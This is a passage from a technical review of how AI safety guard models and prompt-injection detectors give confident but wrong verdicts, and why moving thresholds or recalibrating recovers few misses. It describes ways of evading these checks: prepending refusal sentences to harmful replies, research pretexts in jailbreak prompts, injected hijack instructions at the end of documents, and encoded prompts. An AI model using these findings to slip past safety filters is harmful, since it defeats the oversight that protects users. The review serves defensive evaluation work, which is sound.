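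These results are a strong reason to distrust counts of confident misses that use another guard as the standard. They are a weaker reason to doubt the 30 misses in the offline test, where three people labelled each item. The audit's final label usually rests on one person's judgement. The audited replies were also unusual, because training had pushed the model towards replies that Jev scores as safe, which may have left mostly borderline cases by the end. But similar borderline replies could well be among the 30, since people may often disagree about the replies that guards get confidently wrong.

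The audit also found two harmful replies among the 83 substantive answers (not refusals) that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had rated safe. About 95% of the replies in the wider pool were refusals, so this works out to only 0.1% of all replies that both rated safe. Agreement between the two guards was therefore a good sign of safety in this setting, but two cases are too few to estimate how often such agreement is wrong when the model does answer.

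### Replies, plain prompts and jailbreak prompts

Most of these figures come from ordinary test material rather than from guards' responses to jailbreak prompts. In the offline test, Jev, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard judged finished replies. Some of those replies answered adversarial prompts, but Lee and colleagues don't separate them from replies to plain ones. Some of the harmful prompts in their training runs came from WildJailbreak, so the audit may include replies to jailbreaks, but there too the annotators judged the replies. Lek and colleagues' averages cover prompts and replies from general safety test sets. *Safety-Flag* mixes prompts, replies and other statements, and only its WildGuardMix items were chosen to include adversarial prompts.

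The rate of confident misses on jailbreak prompts could be higher or lower than in the offline test. Liu and colleagues found that guards were better calibrated on replies than on the attack prompts that produced them, which suggests that the test may understate the problem. But WildGuard's scores on those prompts were often near the middle of the range, so fewer of its misses may be confident.

The most direct evidence on jailbreak prompts comes from Ahmed and colleagues' small filter, which gave confident safe scores to all 60 prompts that used a research or teaching pretext. But 60 prompts of a single type are not enough to estimate how often missed jailbreaks in general get confident safe scores.

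Jev itself seems to handle jailbreak prompts fairly well. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) tested it on six benchmarks covering prompt injection, jailbreak prompts and harmful content. With adjusted thresholds, Jev's accuracy ranged from 87% to 99%. The jailbreak prompts came from WildJailbreak and JailbreakBench, which also supplied harmless requests for comparison.

On a test set that is half attacks, a judge with 87% accuracy could still miss up to 26% of the attacks, and it could be highly confident in every miss. Yixuan Liu's *Evaluating System One Models for Agent Security Decisions* (2026) studied Jev and similar judges on decisions about the security of AI agents. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the paper, high average accuracy can hide whole groups of attacks that these judges label safe with high confidence.

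## Why a guard can be sure and wrong

A guard can be confidently wrong because it has learned short cues that happened to go with a label in its training data. In the clearest test, researchers added a refusal sentence to harmful replies, and WildGuard changed its label from harmful to harmless on 38% of them. Guards may also be confidently wrong because their score compares only two labels, so it can't show that a text resembles neither kind of training example, and because several guards output "safe" when they have nothing to judge. Most tests of these explanations measured changed labels or calibration errors, not the guard's confidence on each harm it missed.

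### The score compares two labels and ignores their strength

A guard's score depends only on the gap between its two logits, not on how high they are. If the logits are 12 for "safe" and 5 for "unsafe", the gap is 7 and the guard's confidence in "safe" is 0.999. Logits of −3 and −10 have the same gap, so they also give 0.999.

The lower pair of logits could be a warning sign in two ways. First, some other token may have scored higher than either label. If a third token had a logit of 8, the model would give "safe" a probability of about 1 in 60,000 and would almost certainly write something else, yet the two-label score would still be 0.999. Two of the guards Young tested sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. Second, low logits may mean the model was trained on little text of this kind.

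Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue for the second reading. They think a token's logit grows as the model meets similar situations in training. They imagine one model that has seen a question three times, with three different answers, and another that has seen it 3,000 times, with the same three answers. Both models give the same probabilities, but the second has learned from far more examples. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) measures uncertainty from raw logits for the same reason.

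This argument applies only partly to guards, because it concerns words that can be right at the same time, such as the names of two presidents. Ma and colleagues accept that relative strength is a good guide when the options exclude each other, as "safe" and "unsafe" do. It's also unclear whether training gives the level of the logits any meaning, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the training loss unchanged. Ma and colleagues reply that the loss splits into several terms, one of which penalises such a shift. But the total loss still doesn't change, so the other terms must cancel that penalty.

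Image classifiers offer better evidence, because their labels do exclude each other. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) combines all the logits into one number, the energy:

$$E = -\log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

Higher logits give a lower energy. In the paper's example, a classifier's confidence was 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on an image from an unfamiliar dataset of house numbers, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. For the two pairs of logits above, the energies would be about −12 and 3. The paper found that energy also detected unfamiliar images better than confidence did in its wider experiments.

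A matching test on a guard would compare the energy of plain and disguised requests. Liu and colleagues used only the two-label score. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the same formula for models that judge images and text, but also checks how much of the probability across the full vocabulary falls on the two labels. That check may be less useful for a dedicated guard, since training it to answer with one of two words probably pushes their share close to 1 on almost any input.

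The formula can't explain why the guard scores the wrong label higher. A gap of 7 in favour of "safe" has to come from the model itself. The two-label score only hides a possible sign that the model had little basis for its choice.

### "Safe" as the default answer

The gap may come partly from a bias toward "safe" regardless of the input. Liu and colleagues tested for this by giving guards a single space instead of a prompt, the word "unsafe" on its own, or a space for both the prompt and the reply. The table shows the probability of "safe" in each case, in percent.

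| Guard | Blank prompt | The word "unsafe" | Blank prompt and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 92.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 99.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 18.2 | 73.1 |
| Aegis-Permissive | 53.1 | 16.5 | 53.1 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 29.4 | 9.5 | 29.4 |

The three guards that judge only replies also leaned towards "safe" on blank input, with probabilities of 89% to 99%.

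"Safe" is the right label for a blank prompt, so these high scores aren't errors. They indicate how each guard leans before it has any evidence. In logits, WildGuard leans towards "safe" by about 5.3 units and Aegis-Defensive towards "unsafe" by about 0.9. The word "unsafe" shifts this lean by 1.4 to 2.9 units in all six guards, so the guards differ much more in their initial lean than in their response to the word. Three of the six still labelled the single word safe, WildGuard with 92% confidence, although Liu and colleagues write that it can make many guards confidently predict "unsafe".

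The step from blank prompts to disguised harms is an inference. If a disguise hides everything the guard would detect as harmful, the guard has little more evidence of harm than it would from a blank prompt, and its score may fall towards the default. The low scores that Ahmed and colleagues' filter gave to undecoded text would fit this. But a disguised prompt, unlike a blank one, can contain hundreds of words, any of which may raise or lower the score.

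WildGuard has the strongest default of the six guards but the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on attacked prompts, so this comparison doesn't support the simple idea that a stronger default makes a guard worse calibrated.

Liu and colleagues also tried a repair that amounts to a more direct test. Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by its probability on a blank prompt, then rescales the two results to add up to 1. This subtracts the default from the logit gap, so a blank prompt scores exactly 0.5. On the attacked prompts, ECE fell by between 2 and 25 percentage points for all five guards that lean towards "safe", but rose by 14 points for Aegis-Defensive, the one guard that leans towards "unsafe".

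The default explanation predicts this direction, but other explanations would also make it likely. The attacked prompts all seem to be harmful, so almost any shift towards "unsafe" would improve a guard's ECE on them. On OpenAI's moderation set, which is mostly harmless, the same correction raised WildGuard's ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%. Even after the correction, ECE on the attacked prompts ranged from 26% to 59%, so removing the default left most of the error.

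It isn't clear why WildGuard scores a blank prompt as 99.5% safe. The score more likely reflects something the guard learned about very short or empty prompts than the proportion of safe examples in its training data. Guards often train on more harmless than harmful text, and a model with no other evidence could default to that proportion, but reaching 99.5% this way would require 199 safe examples for every unsafe one. If the score is specific to short prompts, it may be a poor guide to how WildGuard scores long, disguised ones.

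### Short cues in the training data

In ordinary guard training, the model learns from one token per example, the verdict. Lek and colleagues argue that this rewards the model for using any feature that separates the two labels in the training data, even one that has little to do with harm.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains how this happens in classifiers generally. If a cue goes with one label in most of the training examples, the model can use it to classify those examples correctly and confidently. Those examples then have almost no further effect on training, so the model doesn't learn the features that matter and overfits to the few examples where the cue fails.

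The size of this effect follows from the usual training loss. If the model gives the correct label a probability q, the loss is −log q, and its slope with respect to the logit gap has size 1 − q. When the model already gets an example right from a cue, with q = 0.99, the slope is therefore 0.01, a fiftieth of the 0.5 it would be if the model were unsure, with q = 0.5.

Lek and colleagues looked for signs of such cues in existing guards. They revealed each XSTest prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recomputed the unsafe probability after every step. Ordinary guards' scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when an unsafe-sounding fragment appeared, while those of the team's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, changed more smoothly. A jump isn't necessarily a fault, since a single word can determine what a request is about. Stronger evidence comes from their example in which moving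 a request for credit card details within the prompt could reverse the verdict.

A more systematic test of position placed the harmful part at the start, middle or end of a prompt and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several guards did much worse when the harmful part came early in a long prompt, and Mistral Large 3 had a similar weakness in BELLS-O. LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best F1 throughout. The difference may come from the architecture more than the training target. Most guards process text from left to right and classify it at the end, whereas LLaDA-Guard uses the text on both sides of each word.

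Another test checks whether a guard's verdict on a reply depends on the reply itself. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The correct label was "safe" both times.

| Guard | Rise in average unsafe probability | Rise in share labelled unsafe (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.386 | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 0.292 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.206 | 20.8 |
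| Llama Guard 4 | 0.138 | 13.2 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.122 | 14.0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.099 | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.019 | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.008 | 0.0 |

These figures give some idea of confidence. If the replies that changed label account for all of WildGuard's rise, their scores moved by about 0.95 on average, nearly the full range. If other replies contributed, those scores moved less.

When Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on blank replies, it gave an average "safe" probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones.

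NemoGuard and ShieldGemma also predict a verdict token, but they had the smallest changes in the table. Both use separate instructions for prompts and replies. A guard can therefore avoid this mistake without a new training method.

### Cues that make harmful text look safe

The prompt-reveal and reply tests mainly show cues that raise the score, which leads to false alarms. For the guard to miss a harm, a cue must lower the score, or a cue the guard relies on must be absent.

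*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cue of this kind. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled harmless. In the training data of GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A model trained on such data can learn that the wording of a refusal means "safe", even when harmful content follows it.

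To test this, they added a refusal sentence to the start of replies that annotators had labelled harmful, and left everything else unchanged. They tried three phrasings and counted a reply as a failure if at least one of them changed the guard's label from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that weren't refusals. The table gives the failures as a percentage of the 282 harmful replies.

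| Guard | Trained on | Refusal added | Other sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GuardReasoner data | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GuardReasoner data | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis 2.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard had caught 67.4% of these replies in their original form, so adding refusals made it miss more than half of the ones it had caught. More complete refusals had a larger effect. With one phrasing, failures rose from 5% for a fragment to 21% for the whole sentence. The smaller versions of GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were generally more vulnerable than the larger ones.

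Mistaking the whole reply for a refusal seems to explain only some of the guards' errors. Some guards also report whether a reply is a refusal, and that label often stayed the same when the harm label changed. WildGuard changed its refusal label in 62% of the cases where a refusal sentence made it change "harmful" to "harmless". For Qwen3Guard 8B the figure was 19%.

Feng and colleagues then suppressed a small set of neurons and attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between words) that they had linked to the effect. The average failure rate across seven guards fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards' F1 at recognising genuine refusals changed by at most about 2 points. This is good evidence that a learned cue causes some missed harms. It doesn't show how confident the guards were, because the researchers recorded only labels. They also tested replies, not disguised prompts.

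The two guards trained on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 data were barely affected. That dataset includes 5,200 extra safe replies to harmful prompts. The replies vary in approach, with some explaining the danger and others offering different help, so refusal wording is a less reliable sign of the label "safe". The guards differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the choice of training examples matters at least as much as using a verdict token.

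In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) reached a similar conclusion about detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin trained probes on language models' activations, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples. Several of the datasets contain only attacks and several contain only harmless text, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by identifying which dataset each came from.

The probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. Depending on the model, between 28% and 44% of the most important features helped only when particular datasets were in the training data. Shortcut learning can happen in any classifier that learns only from labels, including probes, which don't write a verdict token as some guards do.

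### LLaDA-Guard as a test of the cue explanation

If guards depend on short cues because of verdict-token training, a guard that has to account for the whole text should be better calibrated. Lek and colleagues based LLaDA-Guard, released in September 2026, on this idea.

The guard is based on LLaDA, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. To judge a prompt, the software marks it as "safe", hides about 15% of its tokens and records how probable the model considers the hidden originals. It does the same with the prompt marked as "unsafe", and averages over three random choices of hidden tokens for each label. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two labels explain the text:

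$$s = \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

If the text is 19 times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe", then s = log 19 = 2.9 and p = 0.95. The formula assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. When the text is a reply, the user's prompt is included under both labels, but only the reply's words count towards the score, which should tie the verdict more closely to the reply.

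This design only partly removes the reward for relying on short cues. One term of its training loss rewards the model for reproducing the text under the correct label, which requires attention to all of the text. The other term is an ordinary classification loss on p, which the model could still reduce by relying on a few words that strongly separate the labels.

Like the two-label score, this score discards the absolute evidence for each label and keeps only the difference. Log-likelihoods of −40 under "safe" and −47 under "unsafe" give a confidence of 0.999 in "safe", and so do −400 and −407. A strange text can therefore get a confident score even if it is very unlikely under both labels.

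LLaDA-Guard had a lower average ECE than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard (0.0875 against 0.1384). But more than half of the difference comes from two of the seven test sets, OpenAI's moderation set and the all-harmless PHTest. Lek and colleagues also ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which makes false alarms more likely. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about missed harms.

Llama Guard 3, an ordinary verdict-token guard, came much closer (0.0951). Its average ECE is lower than LLaDA-Guard's on the six sets other than BeaverTails (0.067 against 0.079). LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven sets. It is well calibrated across a range of material, but these results don't show that it is far better calibrated than every other guard.

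In an appendix experiment that kept the base model fixed, Lek and colleagues had the trained LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict token directly instead of scoring the text under each label. On five test sets, average F1 was 79.2% with the direct verdict and 83.3% with the usual method. (The second figure is recalculated because the published average doesn't match the other results.) The average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking, was 88.9% with the direct verdict and 91.6% with the usual method.

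This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method because both versions use the same weights. Those weights come from training the model to score text under a given label, so the direct version performs a task it wasn't fine-tuned for. It would be fairer to train the base model separately for each task on the same data. The appendix also gives no ECE for the direct version, so the experiment can't show whether scoring the text improves calibration.

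Two other features of LLaDA-Guard could explain part of its good calibration. Averaging over several random choices of hidden tokens lowered its ECE in a separate test, and similar averaging might help other guards too. Also, about 71% of its training examples come from Aegis 2.0, and guards trained on that dataset resisted the refusal cue. The paper doesn't test jailbreak prompts separately, and Lek and colleagues warn that its results don't guarantee protection from attacks that adapt to the guard.

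### What theory predicts far from the training data

An older explanation of confident errors has nothing to do with guards or cues. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of neural network gives almost full confidence to its predictions on nearly any input far enough from its training data.

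The proof concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. If you take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, with two labels, the logit gap is

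$$z_{unsafe} - z_{safe} = \alpha\,(v_{unsafe} - v_{safe}) \cdot x + (a_{unsafe} - a_{safe})$$

where the v's and a's are constants for that region. As α grows, so does the gap, unless the two v's are identical or their difference happens to be at right angles to x. Once the constant term no longer matters, doubling α doubles the gap. A confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.99, then 0.9998, and approaches 1. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit.

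Some classifiers avoid high confidence far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that a network whose units respond only near stored training points gives all labels almost equal probability on distant inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class removes the problem because that class dominates far from the data, but most guards have no such class.

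The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models. It needs inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that even images don't meet this condition, since pixel values have a fixed range. A prompt can't be scaled up either, because it is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Modern language models also aren't piecewise linear, and they usually rescale their internal activations just before computing the logits, which limits how large the logits can get. But this limit does little to prevent high confidence, because a gap of 4.6 between logits is enough for 99% confidence.

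Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency in practice. As inputs became less like the training data, their classifiers' predictions usually moved towards the proportions of the labels in training. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker activations in the network, so its fixed constants had more influence on the output. A guard that behaved this way after training on data that was 68% safe would label very strange prompts safe with a confidence of only about 0.68. WildGuard's middling scores on many attacked prompts fit this account better than they fit the theorem.

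Most of this evidence comes from images. The one text experiment used product reviews and a small language model. To make the test data less like the training data, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews the model had misclassified. This weakens the result, since models tend to be less confident about their errors anyway.

Their exceptions also matter for guards. When they altered images to fool a classifier, the activations became stronger and the predictions moved further from the label proportions. A model that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise, possibly because it responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore still produce an extreme score if it contains something the model treats as a cue.

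Both theories concern inputs far from the training data, but many disguised requests may not be far from it. A harmful request presented as teaching material shares most of its words with ordinary questions from students, which a guard has probably learned to label safe. This matches Yi and colleagues' account of disguises in chat models. If the same happens in a guard, its confidence comes from the prompt's resemblance to familiar harmless text, and a measure of how unusual the prompt is may not reveal the mistake.

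## Why moving the threshold recovers few confident misses

To catch a missed harm, the threshold must be at or below that harm's score, and the filter then also blocks every harmless prompt that scores at least as high. Confident misses score near zero, as does most harmless traffic, so catching them usually means blocking a lot of ordinary text. Recalibration, which rescales the filter's scores, doesn't avoid this problem, because the usual methods don't change how prompts rank by score. In one test, three attack detectors already had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028 and still missed 69% to 97% of one kind of injected instruction. Lowering the threshold does help when the missed harms score above most harmless traffic, even if their scores are low.

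### Temperature scaling keeps the order

Temperature scaling divides the gap between the two logits by one fitted number, T:

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{unsafe} - z_{safe})/T}}$$

A T above 1 makes every score less extreme. In terms of odds, it takes the T-th root.

Suppose a guard gives a disguised harmful request an unsafe probability of 0.002 (odds of 1 to 499) and a harmless prompt 0.001 (odds of 1 to 999). Temperature scaling with T = 3 takes the cube root of these odds, giving about 1 to 7.9 and 1 to 10, so the new scores are 0.112 and 0.091. Neither prompt looks almost certainly safe anymore, but the two are still in the same order.

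A threshold of 0.1 on the new scores would separate them. A score of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. Reversing the scaling cubes those odds to 1 to 729, a probability of about 0.0014. The operator could therefore have blocked exactly the same prompts by setting the threshold on the original scores to 0.0014. If the threshold stays at 0.5, temperature scaling changes no verdicts, because dividing the gap by a positive number can't change its sign.

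### The cost in false alarms

Whether 0.0014 is a sensible threshold depends on how much harmless traffic scores above it. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, its guard misses 200 of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.0014 catches the 100 that score between the two values. The table shows how many additional false alarms this causes, depending on what share of the 999,000 harmless prompts scores in the same range.

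| Harmless prompts between 0.0014 and 0.5 | Extra false alarms per day | False alarms per recovered harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 10 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 100 |
| 5% | 49,950 | 500 |
| 20% | 199,800 | 2,000 |

Even if 95% of harmless prompts score below 0.0014, the service blocks about 50,000 more harmless prompts a day. An operator who considers a missed harm nine times as bad as a false alarm would accept at most 900 extra false alarms for 100 recovered harms. To stay within that limit, no more than about one harmless prompt in 1,100 could score in this range.

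*Safety-Flag* gives a general formula for this trade-off. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, the average cost per item is

$$R = (1 - \pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

where FA and Miss are the false-alarm and miss rates. When harm is rare, the first term dominates. With 1% of traffic harmful and λ = 10, the cheapest of the six general-purpose models in the study is OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items. Its cost is 0.15. A filter that never flagged anything would cost only 0.10. (The benchmark's harmless items include many that look harmful, so false alarms on ordinary traffic would probably be rarer than this calculation assumes.)

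The shares in the table are invented, but the higher rows seem plausible given some real scores. In Lee and colleagues' test of the commercial judge Jev, a threshold of 0.01 would have caught about 25 of Jev's 30 confident misses, but it would also have flagged more than half of the harmless replies.

### Detectors with thresholds already near zero

*Confidently Wrong* tests three prompt-injection detectors whose thresholds are already very low: one from the company Protect AI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Each detector's threshold was the score that only 1% of ordinary harmless prompts reached. The detectors judged 150 "hijack" instructions, placed at the end of documents to make a chat model change the form or language of its answer. They also judged 778 documents without injections.

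The last two columns show the results with a new threshold, chosen so that about 1% of the harmless documents reached it. Error rates are in percent.

| Detector | Original threshold | Hijacks missed | Harmless documents flagged | New threshold | Hijacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 69.3 | 39.7 | 1.000 | 99.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.004 | 69.3 | 14.5 | 0.013 | 96.0 |
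| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.021 | 96.7 | 2.7 | 0.059 | 100.0 |

The new thresholds are higher than the old ones because the documents caused more false alarms than ordinary prompts did. At its original threshold, ProtectAI-v2 flagged a larger share of the harmless documents (39.7%) than of the hijacks (30.7%). Lowering that threshold would catch more hijacks, but harmless documents would make up a large part of what it blocked.

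With thresholds this low, every miss must have high confidence. At a threshold of 0.004, for instance, every miss has a confidence of at least 0.996. But the missed attacks also scored well below the thresholds on average. Their average scores were between about 0.001 and 0.007, which is 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold, depending on the detector and the type of attack.

These are small classifiers, and the hijack instructions contain no harmful content, so the result may not carry over to guard models and jailbreak prompts. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* tests harmful requests directly, with a filter that uses a harmfulness score taken from inside Llama 3.1 8B. Of 100 harmful requests in jailbreak wrappers, 27 got a harmful answer from the model and 73 failed. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the filter flagged 31 of the failed attacks but only 4 of the successful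 ones. Raising the target to 10% caught another 28 failed attacks and 4 more successful ones.

Accepting more false alarms therefore mostly helped catch attacks that would have failed anyway. The exact figures are uncertain because only 27 attacks succeeded. The pattern may also be weaker for guard models, since Llama Guard ranked successful attacks about as high as failed ones in the same test.

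### Recalibration on attacked prompts

Liu and colleagues tried three recalibration methods on the 602 attacked HarmBench prompts. For the first, temperature scaling, they fitted each guard's temperature on the plain prompts of XSTest, which they chose for its small size, and applied it to the other test sets because some had no separate data for fitting. The second, contextual calibration, shifts every logit gap by the same amount so that a blank prompt scores 0.5.

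For a guard with two labels, this correction affects decisions in the same way as moving the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores gives the same decisions as a threshold on the original scores equal to the blank prompt's unsafe probability. The last column gives this equivalent threshold. The other columns give the expected calibration error (ECE) in percent.

| Guard | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Equivalent threshold |
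|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 69.3 | 65.6 | 58.7 | 0.245 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 59.6 | 57.6 | 35.0 | 0.011 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46.2 | 44.5 | 36.3 | 0.095 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 40.4 | 40.8 | 54.5 | 0.706 |
| Aegis-Permissive | 54.4 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 0.469 |
| WildGuard | 34.9 | 34.3 | 26.2 | 0.005 |
| Average | 50.8 | 49.1 | 43.9 | |

Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE by only 1.7 percentage points, and contextual calibration lowered it by 6.9. The published averages (54.0% before calibration, 52.1% with temperature scaling and 43.3% with contextual calibration) would put the gain from contextual calibration at 10.7 points, but they don't match the table's rows. The first two leave out WildGuard, and the third matches neither the average of all six guards nor the average without WildGuard.

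The third method, batch calibration, raised the average ECE to 54.2%. It is equivalent to setting the threshold at the average unsafe probability of a batch of prompts. If the whole batch is harmful, the method treats the guard's correctly high unsafe probabilities as bias and lowers them.

Almost any shift towards "unsafe" lowers ECE on a set that seems to be entirely harmful, so a lower ECE after contextual calibration doesn't show how many missed attacks the guard now catches. But the original Llama Guard's ECE of 58.7% after calibration does mean that it still labelled at least 17% of the prompts "safe", because a wrong label can add at most 1 to the total error and a correct label at most 0.5.

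Such low thresholds can worsen calibration on sets that include harmless prompts. WildGuard's equivalent threshold of 0.005 brought its ECE close to zero on two sets of plain harmful requests, but raised it from 5.0% to 25.5% on XSTest and from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless. False alarms are probably the reason, since the correction moves every score towards "unsafe".

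The corrected figures also conflict with other published data. Llama Guard 2 missed 8 of the 100 harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. After the correction, every prompt it had caught should have a confidence of at least 0.989, so its ECE should be no higher than about 9%, but the published figure is 15.0%. WildGuard's ECE of 26.2% on the attacked prompts is also too high for a guard that missed only about 13% of them. Either the correction used different blank-prompt scores, or the error rates and the ECEs come from different sets of predictions. If the predictions differ, there is much less reason to think that WildGuard gave middling scores to many of the attacks it caught, because that inference combined its F1 with its ECE.

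### Why temperature scaling looks better elsewhere

*Safety-Flag* reports a much larger benefit from temperature scaling. Fitting one temperature for each of its six general-purpose models cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, all above 1, so all six models had been overconfident.

The main difference is probably the data. Hu pooled the items from all the datasets, fitted the temperature on a random half and measured ECE on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of harms. Hu repeated this with 20 random splits. Liu and colleagues fitted on plain prompts and tested on attacks. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison isn't exact.

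Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test that supports this explanation. Llama Guard 3's ECE on the WildGuardMix test prompts was 20.5%. A temperature fitted on XSTest lowered it only to 20.4%, while one fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data lowered it to 16.4%. The other two Llama Guards also improved more with the temperature fitted on WildGuardMix.

Recalibration can make calibration worse on new data. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* uses Platt scaling, which fits a constant as well as a multiplier for the logit gap. The scaling lowered the ECE from 4.5% to 0.9% on the kind of data used for fitting, and helped on five other kinds. But on prompts translated out of English and back, where the scores were already well calibrated, it raised the ECE from 4.1% to 17.1%.

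Better calibration on familiar data doesn't recover missed harms either. Temperature scaling cut OLMo-2-7B's ECE from 12.7% to 4.5% or less, but the model still missed 54% of the harmful items at a threshold of 0.5. Its scores did become better estimates of the probability of harm. An operator who wants to block anything with at least a 10% chance of being harmful can therefore set the threshold to 0.1 and get roughly that, as long as the traffic resembles the data used for fitting.

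### Scores piled up at zero and one

Some guards leave almost no room to choose a threshold. GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard for text and images, writes out its reasoning (about 238 tokens) before its verdict, and 99.8% of its verdict scores after that reasoning were at zero or one. Na compared it with ResponseGuard, the single-vector guard that Na released in July 2026, which gives a graded score.

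This is a problem for operators who want a different balance of errors. If 10% of harmless replies score 1, no threshold can reduce false alarms to 1% without missing most of the harmful replies that also score 1. When Na limited false alarms to 1%, GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches. At that rate, a guard that normally caught 80% of harmful items would catch about 8%.

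That test made the filter stricter about false alarms, but the large number of scores at zero also causes trouble when the threshold is lowered to catch more harm. A missed harmful reply that scores zero has the same score as nearly all the harmless replies, so any threshold low enough to catch it blocks them too.

The scores are probably extreme because the guard's written reasoning reaches a conclusion before the guard gives its verdict. The verdict token then only repeats that conclusion, so its probability is a poor indicator of how hard the decision was. Running the guard again also adds little gradation. When Na had it write new reasoning for the same text, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of cases.

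Some of the ties may come from rounding. Na ran the models in a number format with about three significant digits, which rounds many different probabilities near one to the same value. Using the logit gap instead of the probability might restore some of their ranking, though Na didn't test this.

ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling, so there is more room to adjust its threshold. But Na doesn't report its recall at the same 1% limit, and the study covers only one reasoning guard and one family of benchmarks.

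### When a lower threshold does help

Whether a lower threshold can recover a missed harm depends on how the request ranks against harmless traffic, not only on how confident the guard was. If a disguised request scores 0.002 and 99.99% of harmless traffic scores below 0.001, a threshold of 0.0015 catches the request and flags at most 0.01% of harmless traffic.

The fourth detector in *Confidently Wrong* is Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model asked whether a text contains an injected instruction. With a threshold chosen on ordinary prompts, it missed 80.5% of the hijack instructions, and its average confidence on those misses rounded to 1.000. Yet its AUROC was 0.909, so it usually ranked hijacks above harmless documents. The threshold flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, well under the intended 1%. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more hijacks within the 1% limit, though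 the paper doesn't report how many.

The smaller Prompt Guard 2's average error and squared error on 396 jailbreak prompts imply that at least 17% of them scored below 0.5, but only 8.3% scored below its threshold of 0.021. Using 0.021 instead of 0.5 therefore recovered at least half of the misses. However, it also flagged 19.6% of the harmless prompts in that set, a high false-positive rate.

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, choosing a new threshold with labelled examples from WildJailbreak raised F1 from 0.559 to 0.664 on that dataset, where the AUROC was still 0.850. When the researchers encoded both harmful and harmless prompts, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing. No threshold or recalibration can help in that case, because the scores no longer separate the two groups.

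An operator can check which situation applies by scoring a sample of known disguised harms and a sample of ordinary traffic, then counting how much of the traffic scores at least as high as the harms. Ordinary traffic is enough to estimate how many more requests a lower threshold would flag, but estimating how many more harms it would catch requires the labelled harms. The result holds only for the disguises in the sample.

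### Thresholds that fail after a model update

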